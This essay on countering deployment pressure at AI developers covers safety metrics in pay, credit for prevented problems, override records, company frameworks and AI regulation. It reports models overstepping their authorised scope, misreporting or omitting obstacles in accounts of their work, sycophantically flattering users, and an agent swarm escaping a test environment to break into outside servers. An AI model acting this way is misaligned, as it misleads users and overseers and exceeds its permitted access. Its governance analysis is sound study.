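# Safety metrics, recognition and override records as counterweights to deployment pressure at AI developers

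## Deployment pressure and the three mechanisms meant to counter it

Deployment pressure is the mix of commercial, competitive and career incentives that pushes staff at an AI company to release a model or feature before resolving safety concerns about it. It is strongest at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A frontier developer runs most of the tests on its own models and then decides whether to release them, within limits set by law and by its own published framework. The people who assess a safety concern therefore tend to work for the company that loses money by acting on it.

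Developers can use three internal mechanisms to counter deployment pressure. They can include safety metrics in performance reviews and pay decisions, publicly credit people who prevent safety problems, and require a written justification from anyone who overrides a safety concern. There is little direct evidence on how these mechanisms work at AI developers. Most of the evidence comes from medicine, aviation, finance, software operations and government, and some of it applies better than the rest.

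### From training to release

A developer first trains a base model on a very large body of text and other data, then turns it into a usable product through post-training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes post-training for the models in ChatGPT. Staff first fine-tune the base model on a broad set of good answers written by people or existing models. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to prompts, a set of reward signals scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff choose the signals and how much each one counts, which shapes how the finished model behaves.

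The resulting candidate then goes through several kinds of check. Offline evaluations use fixed test sets to measure things like mathematics, coding and personality. Experienced staff also talk to the candidate, in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations can block a launch. In early 2025, the ones that could do so mostly covered harm that a malicious user could do, while tests for hallucination and deception were used more to track progress. For potentially frontier models, OpenAI adds tests for severe dangers, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people attack the model to find its faults. The last check before the launch decision is an A/B test, in which a small number of real users get the candidate and staff look at their ratings, preferences and usage.

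By 2026, some decisions about whether to proceed came during training, before release. OpenAI now tracks misalignment flags, signs that a model is acting against what people intended, during reinforcement learning, and its *How we measure alignment* lists deciding whether to continue or modify a training run as one of their uses. In July 2026, a swarm of the company's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a hub where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused certain frontier training for two weeks and held some larger runs until 28 August while it set stricter requirements for the training environment. Developers also use new models internally, so public release is one of several points at which someone can call a halt.

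Almost anyone who handles the model can raise a safety concern, including testers, red-teamers, engineers watching a training run, and outside evaluators such as METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face break-in. A safety concern is a stated, logged objection that a model, feature or training run may cause harm or breach the developer's own safety rules. A worry mentioned only in conversation doesn't count until it is logged. The decision owner is the named person with authority to proceed, delay or stop. An override occurs when the decision owner goes ahead while a concern is unresolved. The override record is the document that states the concern, the reasons for proceeding, the conditions and who decided. OpenAI's 2025 account uses "we" throughout and has no named decision owner.

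### Where the pressure comes from

Competition is the most visible source of deployment pressure. When OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model surpassed Anthropic's most advanced ones. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described the company as trying to regain the initiative.

Revenue targets are a separate source of pressure, since a developer without a close rival would still have investors. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that in November 2026 OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after postponing its own stock-market listing, and that it released a new flagship model days before Anthropic's listing. The timing suggests, but does not establish, that fundraising determined the release date.

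Launch dates also add pressure. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described "breakneck speed", with GPT-6 Astra early in September, the GPT-6 Sol and Luna models later that month, and GPT-6.1 Astra due in October. Once a team has a launch date, every open concern becomes a delay, and colleagues can see who is causing it.

Career incentives can also add to deployment pressure. If managers promote people for what they shipped, an engineer who spends a quarter on a test that finds nothing has little to show for it. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) argues that incentives draw effort towards functionality and away from safety work, which people in an organisation often see as cost and delay. Its evidence comes from industrial disasters, including the Boeing 737 MAX, rather than promotion records from AI developers,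 so promotion for shipped work remains the least documented of the four sources of pressure. The nearest testimony concerns resources and comes from Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team. He resigned in 2024 and wrote that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reports his complaint that the team was short of computing power although the company had promised it 20% of the total. Leike was a party to the dispute, but his complaint about computing power is easier to check than his claim about culture.

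The three mechanisms do not address all of these sources of pressure. A company can change its own promotion criteria and launch dates, but it has no control over when a competitor launches.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

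The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, the offline evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but no pre-launch evaluation measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had to weigh the favourable results against what it called "the subjective flags of the expert testers". It relied on the results and launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday staff could see problems in the model's behaviour. Late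 that night they changed its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday they began a full rollback to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest miss was that OpenAI let automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* goes further and treats the release as premature. That may be right, but haste is an inference, because OpenAI's account mentions no deadline or competitor. A company also has reasons to blame poor measurement rather than hurry. The account does show that OpenAI applied an uneven standard of proof by launching on good metrics despite doubts that no metric supported.

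Nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. The testers' unease may never have become a safety concern in the strict sense. If it didn't, a rule requiring a written reason for overriding logged concerns would not have applied.

OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even on qualitative evidence and even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to the launch process, give spot checks more weight in the final decision, and sometimes run an opt-in user trial before launch.

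### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Seventeen months later OpenAI made the opposite decision. On 28 September 2026, a day before its annual developer conference, it said that it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. According to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model had done worse than its predecessor in two unnamed safety evaluations. In testing, the model sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, and it did not always report accurately what it had done. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain as saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and how it reports its work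 to the user.

The model had also become less likely to give up when a task became hard. This was a product benefit, so the decision involved a trade-off. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents the decision as a choice between persistence and staying within authorised limits.

The concern probably prevailed partly because it came with test results and a standard for judging them. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so it was easy to recognise when a successor did worse. The timing also helped. The Hugging Face break-in had happened two months earlier, another OpenAI model had got into an Australian health database, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, had just backed calls for a slower pace. Much of the outside pressure that month favoured caution. GPT-6 Astra was also less than four weeks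 old, which must have made it easier to go without a successor. The case is good evidence that a developer can stop a launch close to its date, but only weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a quieter month.

OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November complicates the picture. With it came the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a system card being the safety report a developer publishes with a model. According to the card's main findings, as reproduced by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new models performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1. This time OpenAI disclosed the regression and still released the models. Outsiders cannot tell whether this was an override, because that depends on whether someone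 inside had an open concern and how the decision owner dealt with it.

### Lopsided credit and the drift it feeds

A launch has a date, users and revenue, and everyone can see who worked on it. A prevented issue, a safety problem that someone found and fixed before it caused harm, leaves little visible evidence. Suppose each of twenty launches has an independent 5% chance of causing serious harm. A manager who delays all twenty for repairs has to answer for twenty delays. On average, nineteen were unnecessary and one prevented harm, but outsiders can't tell which one. A manager who approves all twenty without repairs gets credit for twenty launches and has about a 36% chance (0.95 to the power of 20) of never seeing an accident. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception because its cancellation made the news, though nobody will ever learn what the model would have done to its users.

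The lucky manager will also come to believe that the risk was small. When this happens to a whole organisation, the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls it normalization of deviance. A practice that breaks a safety norm comes to seem normal because it has repeatedly not led to disaster. She developed the idea from the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) retell in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. Engineers had seen erosion in the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, on earlier flights. Each safe return made the next approval easier. The launch schedule had also slipped several times, and the burden of proof had shifted to those who urged caution, who now had to show that a flight was unsafe. On the night of 27 January 1986, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued against launching in freezing weather and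 were overruled. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next day, and all seven astronauts died. According to Vaughan, the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely thought it was safe.

Barkett and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has reversed in the same way at AI developers. They rely on analogy and on other people's writing about the industry, and they acknowledge that their three historical disasters can show how drift operates but not how often it ends in failure. The mechanism is still plausible, and it suggests a specific pattern to look for, in which a developer argues at length for the first exception to a testing rule and attaches conditions, but justifies the fifth by citing the previous four. Drift would be a series of published regressions, each justified by citing the last, rather than a single one like that in GPT-6.2.

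### Where each mechanism acts

Of the three mechanisms, safety metrics in performance reviews and pay act earliest, by influencing what people choose to work on. They can be outcome measures, which count what happened, such as the number of serious incidents, or process measures, which track what people did, such as the share of required tests finished before a release decision. Either kind can backfire if it leads to under-reporting, where people fail to log incidents or concerns, often because logging them has bad consequences for someone.

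Public credit can encourage people to speak up about problems they have noticed, but fear can discourage them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026), he said he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, and that he received nothing in writing. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* carries OpenAI's full reply, in which the company said that the three had violated policies on sensitive information and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers told the company's oversight bodies that they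 feared a chill on open disagreement, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute, but whoever is right, a colleague who does not know why the three lost their jobs has a reason to keep quiet. An award for catching problems has to outweigh that reason.

The written justification comes last and affects how the decision owner handles a concern that has reached them. It is a form of accountable justification, which requires people to write down a reason, visible to others, before acting against a recommendation. This puts some of the burden of proof back on the person who wants to proceed. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend that developers document safety objections, answer them in writing and escalate them outside the management chain that is under pressure to ship. They also doubt that new rules will be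 enough alone, because in all three disasters they examine, people raised concerns through the proper channels and their superiors followed procedure when they overruled them. An override record can fail in the same way if only people waiting for the launch read it.

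## What AI developers have in place and what the law asks of them

Frontier developers already document much about their release decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic publish frameworks that set out who assesses a model's risks and who decides whether to release it, and European and Californian law now requires documents of this sort. An override record can build on these documents. Staff rewards have much less to build on, because European rules mention them only as an example of good practice.

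### OpenAI

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* contains the company's central rules. They cover severe harm in three areas: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (models that speed up AI research itself). A model reaches the High threshold in an area if its abilities significantly increase the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and the Critical threshold if they create an unprecedented one. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

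Staff first run automated evaluations and collect the results in a Capabilities Report. A Safeguards Report covers how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains (the residual risk) and where the evidence is weak. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, reads both reports. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing, or conclude that the safeguards are inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then decides whether to accept the residual risk and approve the launch. The framework therefore identifies who makes the launch decision, which OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o launch did not.

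The Advisory Group has little power. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, chooses its chair, and can make decisions without it, so the group has no ability to "filibuster", as OpenAI puts it. The group must also keep its recommendations as targeted and "non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But nobody is required to tell the committee when the chief executive has rejected the group's advice.

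The rules on records have a similar gap. OpenAI promises to document the reports the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and recommendations. For major deployments, it also promises to publish its reasons for deploying. But the appendix on decision-making does not require the chief executive to answer a recommendation in writing before rejecting it. The file could therefore contain a careful objection and an approval, but no explanation of why the objection was rejected. An override record would supply that explanation, and OpenAI could add one without changing who decides.

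The framework's scope is also narrow. Sycophancy falls outside its three areas, so even if the testers who felt uneasy about GPT-4o in April 2025 had logged a formal concern, it would probably not have reached the Advisory Group. A company that applies its override rule only to catastrophic risks will miss cases like this.

In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how its practices meet Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation". The newer framework adds two kinds of risk, harmful manipulation and loss of control, though OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory. If the residual risk exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI will not deploy the model until further measures bring the risk down. If the risk is acceptable, OpenAI documents why, along with the foreseeable conditions under which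 that justification may no longer hold.

On paper, then, nobody at OpenAI can knowingly approve an unacceptable risk. Deployment pressure would have to act earlier, on the judgement of whether a model has reached a threshold, which OpenAI describes as "holistic". The expiry conditions are more useful to a designer. For example, a company might release a model that can write cyberattacks because it trusts a monitor to catch misuse. If the company has written down that its decision depends on the monitor, evidence that users can evade the monitor is a reason to reopen the decision, and any employee can point to the written condition. Without that condition, someone would have to argue the whole case again when the product already has customers.

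Some of the roles in these documents may no longer exist as described. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks at the end of July 2026, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI denied this and said its research leads for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risk, and self-improvement report to Saachi Jain. The newspaper has not withdrawn its report. Neither side disputes that senior staff within existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, but they disagree about whether that still amounts to a Preparedness team.

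The Frontier Governance Framework lists a Head of Preparedness among the people who can propose changes to it. OpenAI's reply mentioned no such person, and it is unclear whether anyone still holds the post. The bodies that matter most for an override do still seem to exist. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, still names the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee, although it presents review by the group as optional. If Constantin is right that no single team now sees all the risks together, optional review is worse than it would have been a year earlier, because the group is one of the few bodies that can consider evidence from every area together.

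Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, also reported in August that OpenAI was revising the Preparedness Framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company's new monitoring reportedly had a computing overhead of about 20%. That overhead is ongoing and large enough for teams short of computing power to notice, so the monitoring's supporters will probably have to defend it more than once.

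In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, as used in aviation and nuclear power. Developers would then have to justify safety in writing during training, where OpenAI had just had its worst incidents, rather than at launch. For now this is a stated aim, and OpenAI says it is still working on a framework to codify the practice.

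### Anthropic

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, internal experts draft a Risk Report, which sets out the dangers the company has considered, the evidence about each model, the safeguards in place and the risk that remains. It must also explain whether the benefits justify that risk, and if so why. Other staff then criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve the report and make the final decision on any development or deployment plans that depend on it. The approval procedure has no rule for cases where the two disagree.

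Afterwards they must send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and elect some of its directors. This is an advantage over OpenAI's arrangement because a critic inside Anthropic and the chief executive both know that the objection will reach people who aren't waiting for the launch. The policy also requires Anthropic to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, which makes it harder to understate an objection.

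The timing is less satisfactory. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months rather than with each model. It promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For internal use, the analysis is due within 30 days after the company determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, and the next Risk Report reviews decisions made between reports. A justification given after the decision can still expose a mistake, but it can't make the decision owner hesitate beforehand, which is the main purpose of requiring one.

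Both companies also have rules for the argument that a rival will release something just as dangerous anyway. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then acknowledge the change publicly, judge that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, and stay more protective than the rival. At Anthropic, if a comparison with other developers' models plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both approve the Risk Report. Anthropic's rule seems to counter deployment pressure better because it moves the decision away from the executives who feel the competition most, though OpenAI's gives outsiders more to check.

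*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the July text is less strict. It firmly commits Anthropic to delay only when the company has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In other cases, the company says it would strongly consider pausing. The binding commitment therefore does not apply when competition is close, which is usually when deployment pressure is greatest.

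Staff can report a breach of the policy in several ways, including anonymously. At least one person who can receive reports must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer must also go to a board member. This is needed because the officer also approves deployment decisions and would otherwise receive complaints about them. The board gets quarterly updates on all reports, including those that an investigation did not substantiate. These updates are a modest defence against under-reporting, since directors would notice if reports suddenly stopped. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions on its Transparency Hub.

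Anthropic's page on the policy, published in 2023 and updated since, includes an example of a company relaxing its written rules (Anthropic, 2023). In October 2024 the company disclosed several lapses from the policy's first year. It had finished one set of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the interval between evaluations to six months so that staff would not rush the tests. That reason is sensible, but a company whose safety standards were slipping might give the same one. Because Anthropic recorded the lapses and the change together, outsiders can at least compare them with later entries.

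### The EU Code of Practice

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe. The European Commission describes its Code of Practice as a voluntary tool for showing compliance with those duties (*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta was not on the Commission's list of signatories in April 2026.

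The Act is binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models since August 2026. A signatory can cite the Code as evidence that it complies, while a company that has not signed, such as Meta, has to show compliance in some other way. The legal weight of a sentence in the Code therefore depends on how closely it connects to a duty in the Act and on whether it is a commitment or an illustration.

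Signatories to the Code commit to justifying a model's risks in a Model Report, which they give to the EU's AI Office before or at release. Under Measure 7.2, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the report must contain "a detailed justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable", where "systemic" refers to large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The signatory must include its safety margins and "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would "no longer hold". OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same wording, so its expiry conditions probably come from Measure 7.2. The report must also describe how the company decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision.

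A company can delay the full report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it cannot delay its reasons for proceeding, which must be in an interim report. It must also update the report when something materially undermines the justification. The Code's examples include near misses as well as serious incidents, so a near miss can force a company to reconsider a decision it has already made.

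The justification that Measure 7.2 requires in the Model Report is the closest thing in European rules to an override record, and someone outside the company reads it. But it covers the risk of the model as a whole, and the company does not have to list or answer the internal objections it received. A red-teamer could object and be overruled, and the report could omit the objection and still meet every requirement. A company could fix this with little effort by attaching its override records to the report.

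Measure 8.3 deals with culture, and its wording is much weaker. Signatories "will promote a healthy risk culture" and must take appropriate measures so that the people responsible for managing these risks approach them in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code gives "examples of indicators" of such a culture. One is "allowing clear communication and challenge of decisions concerning systemic risk". Another is "setting incentives and affording sufficient independence" for staff who assess and reduce risk, in order "to discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking and encourage an unbiased assessment".

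The Code contains nothing else on incentives. It does not mention bonuses, promotion or any weight for safety, and a signatory could probably meet the measure by promoting a healthy culture in other ways. The text also concerns the staff who assess and mitigate risk, whereas much of the deployment pressure falls on product managers and engineers who do neither. A company could match the example by changing only its safety team's incentives, without changing the launch team's reasons to hurry.

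Other indicators would be easier to check, including anonymous surveys in which staff report feeling comfortable about raising concerns, and internal reporting channels that people actually use. The Code also lists not retaliating against people who provide information about systemic risks to "competent authorities". It is unclear whether that would help in a dispute like the one over the three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed, because METR is not a public authority. In a statement published with the Code, the experts who chaired the drafting recommended that the AI Office set up its own channel for whistleblowers, because existing legal protections were limited.

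The Code is more demanding about who does what. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to divide responsibility for risk across the company, and it describes an arrangement that satisfies the requirement:

- A board committee or an independent body oversees risk management.
- Executives who run research or product development own the risks that their work creates.
- A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process, and must not also run research or product development.
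- An internal auditor or similar person checks that the process is adequate and reports to the board or an independent body.

This sets a common minimum for developers with different internal arrangements. Google (which owns Google DeepMind), Microsoft and xAI have accepted it, although each can adapt the allocation to its own structure. In an override, the head of product may well be the decision owner, and the monitoring executive is the natural person to recommend against the launch and keep the record. Meta has made no such commitment under the Code. The board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary formally oversees risk for European purposes. That satisfies the need for a board on paper, but it is doubtful how much a subsidiary's directors could do about a launch that the American parent wants.

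Measure 8.2 adds that the people with these responsibilities must have enough staff, money, information and computing power. Jan Leike made his complaint about computing power before the Code existed. Today, a safety lead at a signatory who is short of computing power can cite a commitment the company has made to a regulator.

### American laws and the White House Accord

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. They must also publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state. The state's attorney general can seek civil penalties for violations. The Act protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. It has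 no provision on pay, performance reviews or credit for preventing harm.

The companies write their own frameworks, so they largely choose what they will have to obey. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework, which covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic says that this document meets SB 53 and other legal requirements, while its Responsible Scaling Policy remains voluntary. OpenAI similarly separates its Frontier Governance Framework, which it uses for legal compliance, from its Preparedness Framework. As a result, some of the most useful rules for countering deployment pressure, such as requiring the Trust's approval when Anthropic relies on comparisons with competitors, are in documents that the company treats as going beyond the law.

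A developer could put its override rule, or even the share of bonuses that depends on safety, into the framework it publishes under SB 53, and would then have a legal duty to follow it. That duty would make the promise more believable to employees, but it would also give lawyers a reason to make the wording vague. A company that is still experimenting might do better to use the rule internally for a few launches and add it to the framework once it knows what it can keep to.

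New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). GovAI notes that AI developers' own frameworks were a foundation for RAISE, SB 53 and the EU's rules. That may help explain why regulators concentrate on assessments and reports, which developers were already producing, and say so little about how a company treats an engineer who delays a launch.

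The White House Accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so regulators cannot enforce what its signatories promised. A company that wants its staff to rely on an override rule therefore needs to put the rule somewhere other than the Accord.

### Staff rewards

None of these sources specifies how much safety counts in performance reviews or bonuses. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't cover how the company pays or assesses its staff. Neither do the governance rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, though they go into detail about retaliation and non-disparagement agreements. This is only weak evidence about the companies' internal practice, since pay policies usually appear in other documents and few employers publish them. But an engineer cannot learn from these public frameworks whether delaying a launch for a good reason will help or harm their career.

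There are a few partial exceptions. Microsoft has made security a priority in staff reviews, though security is only part of what makes a model safe to release. In non-binding plans published in October 2024, Anthropic proposed an insider-threat programme that would "incentivize risk reporting". The proposal concerned the theft or misuse of sensitive assets by employees and did not specify a reward.

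Anthropic has instead tried setting company-wide goals. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap publishes dated safety targets, such as automating by January 2027 the investigation of attacks that use its models. Anthropic calls the roadmap a "forcing function", meaning that a public deadline should make departments with other priorities cooperate. All full-time employees can read the unredacted version, and the company reports which goals it has met.

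The first months show how strong that pressure is. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two goals, one of which was to write an internal report on how long it should keep user data for safety purposes. In May it decided not to set a follow-up goal to that report because it thought other internal processes would advance the work. It also moved the deadline for the first phase of some experimental security research from 15 May to 30 September, saying it wanted to put the resources into broader security improvements first. Both explanations are plausible, and Anthropic published them, which most companies would not do with a missed internal deadline. But the roadmap attaches no personal consequence to a missed date, so a manager whose bonus depended on a product launch in May would still have had good reason to let the safety goal slip.

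## Choosing what to measure

When a manager's bonus depends on launches, the company can also tie part of it to safety, but whether that helps depends on what the company measures. If the measure is poor, staff may carry on as before or learn to keep incidents out of the log. Sometimes the company would do better to reward launches less.

### An employee with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, developed the standard economic model of this problem. An employer wants an employee to do several things and can measure some of them better than others. Incentive pay then affects how the employee divides their attention as well as how hard they work. In one of their examples, critics expect teachers paid according to test scores to drill the basic skills in the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing.

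In a simple version of the model, the employee divides time among tasks, and the burden of the work depends only on the total time. The employer can't observe t, the time spent on each task, but sees a signal x = t + ε, where ε is random error with variance σ². Pay is a fixed salary plus a reward of α for each unit of x. The employee dislikes uncertain pay, so the employer has to offer a higher salary to compensate. The extra salary for each task is ½rα²σ², where r is how strongly the employee dislikes uncertainty.

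Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, and each hour of shipping work adds 2 to expected pay while each hour of safety work adds 1. An engineer who cares only about pay will spend the whole week on shipping, because that earns 80 and moving ten hours to safety would reduce it to 70. Raising the safety reward to 1.5 doesn't change this choice, because moving ten hours would still reduce pay by 5. At 2, every division of the week earns 80, so the engineer has no reason to refuse a manager's request for ten hours of red-teaming. Real people have other motives, so a smaller reward would probably shift some effort. But a token safety score in a review mostly about launches is unlikely to shift much.

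Matching the rewards at 2 works well only if the company can measure safety work about as well as shipping, and usually it can't. Everyone can see whether a launch happened, but a careful search that finds no fault looks much like a careless one. The company could instead match the rewards at 1 by cutting the shipping reward. The engineer would still have no financial reason to favour either task, and noise in the safety measure would cost a quarter as much, because that cost grows with the square of the reward. But the engineer would also have less incentive to work hard on anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that the same reasoning can apply when the problem is manipulation of the measure rather than random error.

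If the company cannot measure safety work at all, it cannot reward it, and any reward for shipping draws all of employees' time away from safety. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract of this kind is a flat salary, even if the employer can measure the other task perfectly. They assume that people will do a certain amount of work without a bonus and will divide it as the employer asks. That seems reasonable for most engineers, but it is less reasonable for someone who owns many company shares, since launches may raise the shares' value whatever the bonus scheme rewards.

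An employer can get more safety work by rewarding it more or by rewarding competing work less. At an AI developer, removing the number of launches from the promotion criteria might increase safety work more than adding a safety score would.

Employers can also divide the work differently. In the model, the employer does best to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong rewards and the others in a second job with weak rewards, and to make one person responsible for each task. This supports having a separate test team on plain salaries, whose members lose nothing by finding a reason for delay. Some work can't be separated this way, because an engineer who builds a training pipeline can trade care for speed within the same hour. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite evidence from ordinary business. For example, makers of electronic parts tended to employ their own sales staff rather than independent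 agents where they found one person's sales hard to measure. That fits the model, but it doesn't test safety incentives.

### Four tests for a measure

A company choosing a measure can ask whether the person being measured can influence it, whether someone else can verify it, how noisy it is, and how people could game it. The answers are quite different for outcome and process measures.

| Test | Outcome measure: serious incidents in a year | Process measure: share of required tests finished before the release decision |
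|---|---|---|
| Influence | Partial, because attackers, users and luck also affect the count | High, if the person has enough time and computing power |
| Verification | Easy for public incidents, hard for those that only staff know about | Easy, from dated test logs |
| Noise | High, because serious incidents are rare | Low, because each release involves many tests |
| Gaming | Leaving incidents out of the log, or calling them minor | Running shallow tests, or shortening the required list |

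Process measures do better on most of these criteria, but they are only useful if the process prevents harm. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so a team there could have scored 100% for completing the required tests and still launched the same model. A company needs to study outcomes to find out what its list of tests is missing, even if it never scores anyone on those outcomes.

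### How little a clean year proves

Suppose one release team has a true rate of 0.1 serious incidents a year and another has a rate of 0.2. If incidents occur independently at a steady average rate λ, the chance of a year without any is e^(−λ), which is 90% for the safer team and 82% for the other. If an executive who doesn't know which team is which sees one of them have a clean year, the chance that it is the safer team rises from 50% to about 52%. Reaching 95% would take roughly 30 clean years in a row.

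An incident is better evidence, though still weak. A team that has at least one in a year has about a 66% chance of being the more dangerous team, so a company that punished it would be wrong about a third of the time. Among twenty teams that all had the lower rate, about two would have an incident in a typical year.

Even common events need long records. *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) examines the usual American injury measure, the total recordable incident rate (TRIR). TRIR is the number of injuries and illnesses, broadly those that need more than first aid, per 200,000 hours worked, about what 100 full-time employees work in a year. A company with one injury in 200,000 hours has a TRIR of 1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.18 to 5.66. If it has two injuries over the next 200,000 hours, its rate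 doubles, but the difference isn't statistically significant. To report a rate of 1.0 reliably to one decimal place, it would need about 300 million hours of work.

Hallowell and colleagues also report, from 17 years of data, that recordable injuries were almost entirely random and had no discernible link to fatalities. They say the data cover over 3 trillion hours of work, which is hard to believe because it would mean about 88 million full-time workers every year, several times the workforce of the American construction industry. The confidence intervals don't depend on that figure, but the finding about fatalities depends on the data.

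SHP's *Safety Metrics*, a trade-press article, cites evidence against that finding. In American mining research with a very large data set, traditional measures of this kind did predict later fatal accidents. Injury counts may well be informative across a whole industry. According to the article, they are still a poor basis for managers' incentives, because companies misclassify and under-report injuries.

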